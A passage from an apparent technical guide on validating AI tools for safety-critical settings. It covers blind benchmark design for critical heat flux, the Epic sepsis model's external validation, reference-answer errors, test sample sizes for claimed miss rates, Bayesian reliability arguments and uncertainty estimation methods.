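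*Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark in which participants received 24,579 published measurements from 59 sources and could divide them between training and testing as they wished. For a separate blind set, drawn from outside that database, the organisers gave participants only the input values and compared their predictions with the withheld measurements. They also asked anyone submitting several models to rank them beforehand by expected performance, which makes it harder to present whichever model happened to score best as the intended one. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data for Phase II* (Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues, 2025) gives the benchmark's purpose as providing common datasets, blind tests and reproducible evaluation methods.

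The public data had an unusual form of leakage. They included the water's temperature on entering the heated tube and its state on leaving, which, together with the flow, let anyone calculate how much heat the water absorbed, and therefore the heat flux, without knowing anything about boiling. So the organisers removed the inlet temperature from the blind set. They also warned that the length of the heated tube was a likely shortcut, because critical heat flux depends noticeably on it in the public data. Le Corre and colleagues see no reasonable physical justification for this dependence in tubes that are long relative to their diameter.

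*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31 institutions submitted 48 models, nearly all of which used the tube's length. The preliminary results compare the models' errors with those of the lookup table.

| Measurements | Errors of the best models |
|---|---|
| Public database, including the training data | 3 to 5 times lower than the lookup table |
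| Blind set, within the range of the public data | 2 to 3 times lower |
| Blind set, tubes wider than any in the public data | Up to 2 times lower |

The blind set had 560 measurements, about 250 of them outside the range of the public data. The advantage was smaller on the blind set, as one would expect if the public score partly reflects memorised training data. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the blind measurements cover a different mix of conditions and the lookup table came from mostly the same measurements as the public database. OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* page schedules the full results report for the end of 2026.

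A common alternative is to set aside part of the same database for testing. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) used 80% of the measurements for training and 2,458 cases, or 10%, for testing. That was adequate for the paper's purpose of confirming that the models worked inside a reactor simulation code. But a single source contributed 2,928 of the measurements in the database, so a random split would put measurements from the same experiments in both the training and test sets, and a good score would be weak evidence of accuracy on a new experiment.

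The benchmark also included a check that needs few measurements, in which participants predicted the heat flux as one input varied and the others stayed constant. Le Corre and colleagues found that some models gave oddly constant predictions, and that the models disagreed widely wherever there were no data, even inside the nominal range. An operating envelope stated as a minimum and a maximum can hide gaps in the data. The weld tool's claim covers walls from 10 to 40 mm thick, but if no test weld has a wall between 25 and 30 mm thick, the test provides no direct evidence for that range.

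### An outside test of the Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside test in medicine was of a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals. Hospitals had adopted it widely with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used the records to identify the 2,552 patients (7%) who had developed sepsis, then checked the scores the model had given them before that point. With the alert threshold set at 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of these patients (67%). It raised alerts in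 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. A randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as users should before using it. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

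The antibiotic orders matter because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A model that uses these orders can score well by reflecting the doctor's suspicion, which gives the doctor no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 stays at the same university's hospital. The Epic model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time on scores from before they met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors began acting on a suspicion, the figure fell to roughly 50%, the level expected by chance.

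Both studies took place at one institution, so they don't establish how the model performed elsewhere, and neither tested later versions. They do show that a test case for advice must specify a time when the advice could still have changed a decision. The tool should receive only what was known at that time.

### Reference answers

The FDA calls the best available representation of the truth about each case the "reference standard", and asks makers to describe how uncertain that standard is. The strongest reference answers come from a physical examination that is independent of both the tool and the people who labelled its training data. Cutting a weld open provides this kind of answer but destroys the weld, so it is practical only for test pieces and rejected pipes.

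Sometimes developers can instead make cases whose answers they know from the start. One use in ONR's sandbox is an AI system that uses video of falling drops to judge how runny nuclear waste sludge is. The companies will probably build the training set by dropping materials with known flow properties from a test rig.

An owner who physically examines only the flagged welds will find no misses, because every missed defect is in a weld that the tool didn't flag. But few unflagged welds are defective, about 20 of 19,226 each year at the weld tool's original threshold. If a laboratory cut open 500 unflagged welds at random, it would have only about a 40% chance of finding a defect. A non-destructive method such as ultrasound can cover far more welds, but it also misses some defects.

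Where physical confirmation is impossible, the owner relies on experts. The FDA asks how many clinicians took part, what qualifications they had, what information they received, what rules they followed, how their answers were combined, and how much those answers varied. It recommends that the people labeling the data work without knowing each other's decisions. They shouldn't see the tool's output either, since it could influence their judgement.

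Percent agreement, the usual measure, can be misleading when defects are rare. Suppose two radiographers each mark 1% of films as defective, completely at random. They agree on 98% of films (0.99² + 0.01²), nearly always because both call the film sound. Statisticians correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. For these two radiographers, kappa is zero.

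If experts still disagree about a film after discussing it, it is better for the owner to put it in a separate group than to drop it, because the inspector needs help with this kind of case. The owner can then calculate the miss rate twice, counting the disputed films first as defective and then as sound. If the tool meets its claim in only one of these calculations, the dispute affects the result, and the owner needs physical evidence to settle it.

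Errors in the reference answers can make measured performance too high or too low. Suppose the radiographers who labelled the training films also supply the reference answers, and overlook 100 of the 1,000 defective welds in the test set. The tool tends to miss the same kinds of defect, and its misses on those 100 welds are scored as correct.

| | Defects the radiographers found | Defects they overlooked | All defects |
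|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the tool | 27 | 80 | 107 |
| Miss rate | 3% | 80% | 10.7% |

The test can count only the 27 misses in the first column, so it gives a miss rate of 3%. That is well within the claimed 5%, but the true rate is more than twice that limit. The test also counts the tool's 20 correct flags on overlooked defects as false alarms. A larger test of the same kind would reduce random error but would not correct either of these mistakes.

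The opposite error makes a good tool look bad. Suppose the radiographers find all 200 defective welds in a year's films but also mark 1% of the 19,800 sound ones as defective, which is 198 welds. A perfect tool would flag only the 200 real defects, so its measured miss rate would be 50% (198 of 398). When defects are rare, a second look at every film the experts marked as defective is therefore well worth the time.

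### Rare events and artificial cases

ONR notes that defect data for non-destructive testing may be scarce because high manufacturing quality leaves few defects. It advises developers to consider at the outset whether synthetic data or data from other applications would be appropriate. Different kinds of artificial cases can support different conclusions.

| Artificial cases | What they can support | What they leave open |
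|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects: welders make faulty welds on purpose and radiographers X-ray them | Miss rates for each type and size of defect, with known answers | How common each type is in the plant, and whether natural defects look the same |
| Composite films: software inserts an image of a defect into a real film of a sound weld | How misses depend on the size, position and contrast of a defect | The miss rate in use, unless results on real defects match |
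| Fully simulated films | Behaviour under conditions that are hard to produce, such as an unusual X-ray angle | The effects of scratches, poor film development and anything else the simulation leaves out |
| Simulator scenarios for the procedure assistant | Advice during accidents that have never happened | How operators would word their questions in a real emergency |

Artificial cases are better for exposing a fault than for ruling one out. If the weld tool misses a large, obvious seeded crack, it probably has a serious weakness. But finding every seeded crack doesn't show that it will find natural ones, which may be harder to see.

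The FDA asks makers to explain in full how they generated synthetic data and why the data are suitable. For the weld tool, the owner could mix real and artificial films and ask radiographers to tell them apart. If they do no better than chance, that is some evidence that the artificial films resemble real ones, but a model may detect differences that people can't see, such as a slight change in graininess around an inserted defect. The owner could also train a separate model to distinguish the two. If it succeeds, the artificial films contain differences that the weld tool could use as a shortcut, which is especially dangerous when films made with the same software appear in both training and testing.

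The most direct way to check whether artificial defects are as hard to find as real ones is to compare the tool's results on defects of the same type and size. Suppose it misses 3% of 1,000 artificial defects and 5 of 40 real ones. If its true miss rate for real defects were also 3%, the chance of missing at least 5 of 40 would be below 1%, so the artificial defects are almost certainly easier. The owner can't use the 3% as the tool's miss rate for real defects. With only 40 real cases, however, a small difference would go unnoticed, so similar results wouldn't prove that the two kinds of defect are equally hard to find.

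### Scoring free-text advice

The weld tool gives a number, which a tester can compare directly with the reference answer. The procedure assistant's answers have several parts, some of which may be right and others wrong. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, proposes judging the recommended action separately from the diagnosis. For example, a model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but recommend an action that breaks a procedure or comes too late.

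One method converts each answer into a structured record of the diagnosis, the proposed action, the evidence and the checks the model made. It then uses fixed rules to assess the record against a description of the plant and its procedures.

| Stage | Question | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | Answer rejected |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, valid and consistent with the state of the plant? | Answer rejected |
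| T2 | Does the answer show enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, or pass the decision upwards? | Answer rejected |
| T3 | Do the procedures and the tool's authority allow the action? | Answer rejected |
| T4 | Are the physical consequences acceptable? | Answer rejected |
| T5 | How useful is the action compared with other acceptable ones? | Lower rank only |
| T6 | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? | Noted for audit only |

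Suppose the procedure assistant correctly identifies a tripped pump and recommends restarting it, but leaves out the fourth restart condition. The answer passes on diagnosis but fails on action. If a simulation shows that restarting under those conditions damages the pump, the answer also fails on consequences. In ADMITBench, it gets no overall score, rather than the partial credit an average would give, because good marks at one stage can't make up for failure at another. Testers report every failed check so the first failure doesn't hide the rest.

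An assistant that can't identify the fault may still pass if it recommends holding the plant steady, verifying a reading or calling a supervisor when the plant description calls for that response. The simulation of physical consequences must run as far ahead as the plant description or the evaluator's settings specify, so a model can't avoid a delayed failure by considering only the first few minutes.

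Misra and colleagues present a method and software but no results for any model. The first release covers two settings, a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column, and the project team wrote both plant descriptions. All the test cases are public, so a developer could tune a model to them. The rules always give the same verdict on the same record, but engineers wrote them and may have made mistakes. If the plant description omitted the fourth restart condition, the assistant's incomplete answer could pass.

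## How many test cases a claimed error rate needs

Even a representative test set with correct reference answers can mislead if it is small. A weld tool that misses 1 defect in 10 has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding all ten defects in a ten-defect test. Finding all ten is therefore weak evidence that a tool misses at most 5% of defects, and the owner has to work out before testing how many defective welds are needed to support that claim.

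### A test with no misses

Let *p* be the tool's true miss rate and *n* the number of defective welds in the test. The number of misses follows the binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* misses is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* welds out of *n*. With no misses, this reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The owner wants to show that *p* is at most 5%. The test has to fail tools that are worse than this, and the hardest of them to catch is one whose miss rate is barely above 5%. The owner therefore chooses *n* so that a tool with a miss rate of 5% has at most a chance α of passing. For a 95% confidence level, α is 0.05. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α gives

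*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* and α are both 0.05, *n* is 58.4, so the owner needs to test the tool on 59 defective welds with no misses. At this confidence level, *n* is roughly 3/*p* for small miss rates.

At 1 defect in 100 images, collecting these defects from ordinary work takes a long time.

| Claimed limit on the miss rate | Defective welds, with no miss | Ordinary images | Time at 20,000 images a year |
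|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 2 months |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 3.5 months |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 18 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 million | 150 years |

Seeded defects avoid the wait, but the result then applies only to seeded defects.

The smallest possible test, which allows no misses, often fails good tools. A tool that misses only 1% of defects will miss at least one of 59 almost half the time, and so fail. The owner can allow some misses by using a larger test.

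| Defective welds | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 23% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 38 | Almost 100% | 94% |

All four tests support the same claim at the same confidence level. The larger ones mainly make the owner less likely to reject a tool whose true miss rate is low enough. Even with 1,000 welds, a tool that missed 40 (4%) would just fail, because a tool with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 40 or fewer about 8% of the time.

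### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, so a miss on one weld doesn't make a miss on another more likely. It also assumes that the cases are drawn at random from those the tool will meet in use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this very demanding even for a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, because the test has to reproduce the real environment and mix of inputs. Using the system "randomly" does not achieve that.

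Scoring has to be free of errors, which gets harder as the claimed limit falls. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 reference answers. If 1 in 1,000 of those answers were wrong, that would be about 30 errors, whereas a tool exactly at the limit would miss only about three defects.

Finally, the tool in use has to be the one the owner tested. A system that keeps learning during operation doesn't meet this condition, so its owner would have to show that every change it could make to itself is safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases.

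### The same numbers in inspection and reactor analysis

Engineers who qualify non-destructive inspection methods commonly ask for a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence, which is also the target of the weld project in ONR's sandbox. A well-known way to demonstrate this is to test the method on 29 defects and find all of them. A method that detects exactly 90% of defects would find all 29 in 4.7% of such tests (0.9²⁹).

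The 29 defects should be similar in kind and size, because large cracks are generally easier to find than small ones. Engineers who want to know how detection varies with size test defects of many sizes and fit a curve of detection probability against size. They read off the size at which the curve reaches 90%, then increase it to allow for uncertainty in the fit. This method makes better use of each defect, but it relies on the curve having the right shape.

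Nuclear safety analysts use 59 simulation runs to study how hot the metal around a reactor's fuel becomes when the reactor loses coolant. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so for each run the analysts draw a value for each uncertain input at random from its plausible range. The American statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in the 1940s how many draws such a problem needs. The chance that 59 results all lie below the 95th percentile of possible results is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the hottest of 59 runs stays under the safety limit, the analysts can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all possible runs would too. They can make the same claim if the second-hottest of 93 runs or the third-hottest of 124 stays under the limit.

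The required number of runs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on how the results are distributed. The runs are also independent because a random number generator draws the inputs, whereas weld films are not guaranteed to be independent. The method cannot detect an error in the simulation itself, which would affect all 59 runs.

### What raises the number

Setting a separate limit for each subgroup multiplies the number of test cases needed. If the owner sets a 5% limit for each of five defect types, the test needs 59 defects of each type, or 295 in all. If lack of fusion accounts for 1 defect in 10, collecting 59 natural examples takes about 59,000 images, or three years of normal work. A good tool is also more likely to fail at least one of the tests. A tool that misses 1% of every type has only a 5% chance of completing all five without a miss, so the owner would do better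 to use larger groups and allow a few misses in each.

Clustered test cases carry less information than the same number of independent cases. Suppose the test set has four films of each of 59 defective welds. A defect that is faint in one film is often faint in the others, so the 236 films are not independent. To estimate the equivalent number of independent cases, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With four films per weld and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so the 236 films carry about as much information as 94 independent ones. A simpler method is to count welds instead of films and decide beforehand what counts as a miss, such as the tool flagging none of the four films. Clusters can also include more than one weld, since a welder may produce many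 similar defects on the same day.

Deciding whether to continue after seeing the results weakens the test. Suppose the tool misses one of the first 59 defects. The owner might add 34 welds to try to pass the 93-weld test, then extend it to 124 after a second miss. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would then pass about 9% of the time, because it gets three chances. The owner should either fix the number of welds in advance or plan the extra looks and make each one stricter. If the allowed 5% chance of passing such a tool is divided equally among three looks, the tool must find all of 80 defects to pass at the first look.

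Developers often respond to a failure by repairing the tool and restarting the count of test cases. Even for conventional software, this is less conservative than keeping the failure on record and assuming that the repair changed nothing, as shown by earlier work cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). If the weld tool's developers have studied the test films to find out what went wrong, the retrained tool also needs to be tested on new films.

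Choosing the best of several models has a similar effect to repeated looks. If ten models each miss 5% of defects and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one finds all 59 is 39%. The real chance is probably lower, because models trained on the same films tend to miss the same defects. An owner who wants to use the final test to choose a model can divide the 5% allowed chance of a false pass by ten, which raises the requirement to 104 defects without a miss. It usually costs less to choose the model using other films and test only that model on the 59 defects.

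### Repeated runs of a language model

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the procedure assistant may list all four restart conditions in one run and only three in the next. Testers therefore run each question several times, but repeated answers to the same question don't count as separate test cases.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant 100 questions, ten times each. It answers 92 correctly every time, gets four wrong in all ten runs, and gets another four wrong in five of the ten. That makes 60 wrong answers in 1,000, or 6%. Treating the answers as 1,000 independent cases gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.75 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5% to 7.5%.

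This interval is far too narrow, because the test covers only 100 questions. The correct method is to calculate the share of wrong answers for each question and treat the 100 shares as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, which is 0.216 / √100, or about 2.2 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from roughly 2% to 10%.

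More runs would hardly help. With *k* questions and *r* runs of each, the variance of the overall error rate is approximately

*B* / *k* + *W* / (*k* × *r*),

where *B* measures how much the true error rate differs between questions and *W* how much the answers to one question vary between runs. Extra runs reduce only the second term. In this example, even an unlimited number of runs would lower the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.1 percentage points. If the owner had instead asked 1,000 different questions once each and got the same 6% wrong, the standard error really would have been 0.75 points.

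The zero-failure formula works the same way. Correct answers to 59 different questions, each asked once, support an error limit of 5% across questions of that kind, while 59 correct answers to the same question support that limit only for that question. The owner may well want both kinds of evidence for the restart of a pump that cools the reactor.

Repeated runs are most useful for finding intermittent errors. If the assistant omits a condition in 1 run out of 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the error, and ten runs still have a 60% chance. The owner can also make a stricter claim by counting a question as failed if any of its ten runs gives a wrong answer. In the example, 8 of the 100 questions would fail, and the sample size is again 100.

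Developers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose its most likely next word. This makes the answers more repeatable but not more accurate, and the assistant may still answer differently when an operator rewords the question. Rewordings of one question form a cluster, as repeated runs do.

### Where testing alone runs out

Bye's figure for nuclear process control is a failure rate of around one in a million. Showing that a tool meets it would require about 3 million questions with no wrong answer. An expert who took five minutes to score each answer would need around 150 working years.

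Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing a single copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too little data for a good estimate.

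Correcting faults as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the software less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the record of one experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

Combining two systems does not help much either. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. But showing that they are independent means measuring how often they fail together, which again takes a very large number of test cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why independence is unlikely even when separate teams write the programs. Some inputs are harder than others,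 so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a period without failures tells an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. Their answer is that after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours of operation without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To expect a billion failure-free hours with 50% probability, an observer must first see a billion failure-free hours or have strong grounds for confidence before the test begins.

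Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They reject other writers' use of the earlier work as if it set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible since that work, but they argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the scoring can be trusted.

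The argument does not affect the weld tool's 5% limit, but it means that tests alone cannot justify claiming that the tool almost never misses a defect.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Aircraft software meets extreme reliability targets, but Bloomfield and Rushby explain that its approval has never depended on testing alone. Engineers examine the design and construction until they have good reason to believe the software has few or no faults, and testing then strengthens that belief.

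Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine the two. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody has a justified opinion about every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements that the assessor can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable conclusion.

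*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example of safety software that acts only on demand. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor wants to support a weaker claim, that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands.

The least favourable prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate that the assessor's statement allows. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where the software breaks the claim but has the best chance of surviving the test. After *n* demands without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

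0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9999ⁿ).

The assessor's confidence in the claim is 75% before the test, 88% after 10,000 demands and 95% after about 20,500. The zero-failure formula requires 29,956 demands for 95%, so the prior evidence reduces the testing needed by roughly a third. However, the zero-failure 95% concerns how often a test of this kind would wrongly pass bad software, while the Bayesian 95% is how strongly the assessor should believe the claim, given the starting opinion.

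The main objection to the method is that the result depends on that starting opinion. If the assessor begins with 90% confidence instead of 75%, the same formula gives about 8,300 demands. At 50% it gives about 32,700, more than with no prior at all. A modest difference in judgement can change the number of demands required fourfold, which gives an owner who wants to finish testing early a reason to choose an optimistic starting figure.

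Specifying less about the prior can increase the number of test cases needed. Salako and Muhammad compared two ways of supporting a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. With a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, and took the worst case within them. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. After a single failure, it was 52,000 to 63,000. With some other boundaries, the claim can't be supported after one failure, however many successes follow.

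Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor thinks the tests might be positively correlated, confidence in the software can rise as successes accumulate and then start to fall. A very long run of successes could mean that the software is reliable, but it could also mean that the test cases are all too easy or that the scoring misses failures. Confidence doesn't fall like this if the assessor has good reason to think the software might have no faults at all, which is plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a model trained on examples.

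The 75% is hard to justify for a trained model because it requires an understanding of the model's internal operation that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present. An owner could point to the developer's record instead. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which a method that has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects has an expected chance of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) of succeeding again, which is 86% after five projects. But this applies only if the new tool is similar to the earlier ones and someone has shown that each of those met the stricter target of 1 in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 failure-free cases per tool if testing is the only evidence.

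Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore more useful for the conventional software around an AI tool than for the language model itself. The program that counts the restart conditions in a procedure and blocks incomplete answers is short enough for engineers to review line by line. They can defend high confidence in it before testing, then confirm that confidence with a manageable number of tests. They could not do this for the language model.

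## How a tool produces a statement of uncertainty

A miss rate measured in a test applies to a whole population of welds, but an inspector must judge each film individually. The tool can help by attaching a statement of uncertainty to each answer. This can be a probability, an interval such as 4 to 6 mm, or a list of the answers it cannot rule out. Developers can compute these statements by several methods, which fail in different ways.

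### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the weld tool gives each of two films a 20% probability of showing a defect. The first film is blurred. The training data included thousands of films like it, and about 20% of them showed a defect. The second film is sharp, but the training data included very few films of that pipe's type of steel, so the 20% is little better than a guess.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, as with the blurred film. More training films wouldn't reduce it, though a sharper radiograph would. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from having too little data or the wrong kind of model, as with the unfamiliar steel, and more films of that steel would reduce it. The inspector should ask for a new radiograph if the film is blurred, and read the film without relying on the tool if the steel is unfamiliar. The figure is 20% in both cases, so the inspector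 can't use it to decide which to do.

A single number can also hide epistemic uncertainty completely. The tool might just as easily give the unfamiliar steel a probability of 0.1%, because its output depends on which learned patterns the film matches, not on how many similar films the developers had. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), a review of work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, warns that estimates based on noise alone are too optimistic where data are lacking. It adds that many methods allow for random error in the output but not in the inputs, such as error from a temperature sensor. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in the training labels are another source of uncertainty.

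### Classifier scores and temperature scaling

The weld tool's neural network computes two raw scores for each film, one for "defective" and one for "sound". If *g* is the first score minus the second, the stated probability of a defect is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of −6 gives 0.2%. Training adjusts the network to give the correct labels high probabilities. Once a large network classifies almost every training film correctly, which it can do, it can improve its training result only by making the scores more extreme. Its probabilities on new films then tend to be too close to 0% or 100%.

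*Temperature scaling* corrects this by dividing every gap by the same number *T*, the temperature. To choose *T*, the developer needs labelled films that were not used in training. The penalty for each film is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the tool assigned to the correct answer, and the developer picks the *T* with the lowest average penalty. Suppose *T* is 2.

| Gap between the scores | Original probability of a defect | After scaling with *T* = 2 |
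|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| −2.2 | 10% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

The films stay in the same order, so discrimination doesn't change. But the owner must raise the flagging threshold from 10% to 25% to flag the same films as before. At 10%, the tool would flag every film whose original probability was above 1.2%.

One temperature can't correct errors that differ between groups of films. If the tool's probabilities are too extreme for thick welds and too close to 50% for thin ones, any single *T* leaves at least one group wrong. Temperature also can't correct for a difference between the mix of cases in training and in the plant, because 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature. If half the training films showed defects but only 1 weld in 100 at the plant is defective, a film scored at 50% has only a 1% chance of showing a defect there. The developer can correct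 this by subtracting a constant from every gap, here ln(99), or 4.6. Neither adjustment adds any information about the unfamiliar steel.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of models that do the same task. The developer might train five networks on the same films from different random starting weights, or on different samples of the films. The tool states the average of their probabilities, and the spread between them serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty divides exactly into two parts. If the networks give the probabilities *p*ᵢ and their average is *p̄*, then

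*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ.

The first term on the right is the noise that the networks see in the film, and the second is their disagreement. The two films from before might give these results:

| Film | Probabilities from the five networks | Average | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar steel | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 96% | 20% | 0.016 | 0.144 |

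Disagreement accounts for 90% of the uncertainty about the second film, which the inspector would never guess from the average.

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is a good reason to distrust an answer. Agreement is a much weaker reason for trust, because the networks can share a mistake. For example, if all five learned to recognise a workshop's film markers, they will agree on a film from a new workshop and all be wrong. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computing to train and run as a single network.

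### Bayesian and Gaussian-process models

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the possible values of each weight, whereas an ordinary network has a single value. The distribution starts as a prior and narrows as the training data rule values out. The prediction is an average over the remaining possibilities, weighted by their plausibility, so the method works like an ensemble of every network that fits the data.

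Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Adel and colleagues observe that attempts to reduce the computation usually sacrifice some of the calculation's principles. The prior is also a problem. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, caution that Bayesian predictors rely on many assumptions that are impossible to verify or incorrect.

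A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that usually predicts a number, such as the critical heat flux at a given water flow. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and its stated uncertainty grows with distance from the measurements. Suppose the standard deviation is *s* before anyone has measured anything. After one exact measurement at a distance *d*, it falls to

*s* × √(1 − ρ²), where ρ = exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²).

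The length ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar outputs. When *d* equals ℓ, the standard deviation falls to 80% of *s*.

This behaviour suits the gaps in the heat flux data, where a Gaussian process would give high uncertainty even inside the nominal range. But the result depends on ℓ. Doubling ℓ lowers the standard deviation in the example from 80% of *s* to 47%, with no new measurement. When ℓ is fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the measurements are, so even a very surprising measurement doesn't increase it. Engineers can estimate ℓ from the data, but they still have to assume that one length suits the whole range. The exact calculation is also slow for large datasets, since doubling the number of measurements makes it take roughly eight times as long.

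### Token probabilities in language models

The procedure assistant writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. The owner needs access to these probabilities, which many commercial vendors don't provide.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives long answers a low probability. Five tokens at 95% each give 77%, and twenty give 36%. Developers often use the geometric mean per token instead, but this can hide a low probability on the only token that matters. If the assistant states a tank's temperature limit in a sentence of 20 tokens, with 19 of them at 99% and the limit itself at 40%, the geometric mean is still about 95%.

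Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model divides probability between "60 °C" and "sixty degrees" even though they mean the same thing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, adds that these probabilities alone cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Probabilities that the model writes down

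The owner can also instruct the assistant to add a percentage to each answer, which works with any language model and takes almost no extra computation. Alternatively, the owner can ask for several possible answers with percentages that add up to 100%, or let the model use phrases such as "I am not very sure" and convert them into numbers. *SeSE* (2025) describes a related method that asks the model whether a finished claim is true and uses the probability the model gives to "true" as the measure of confidence.

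The tool generates the written percentage as text, just as it generates the rest of its answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that this percentage may reflect a learned style of communication and can change with the wording of the instruction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that better instructions alone don't consistently remove overconfidence.

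Developers can train a model to state better percentages. One training objective sets the penalty for a stated probability *c* at (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²,

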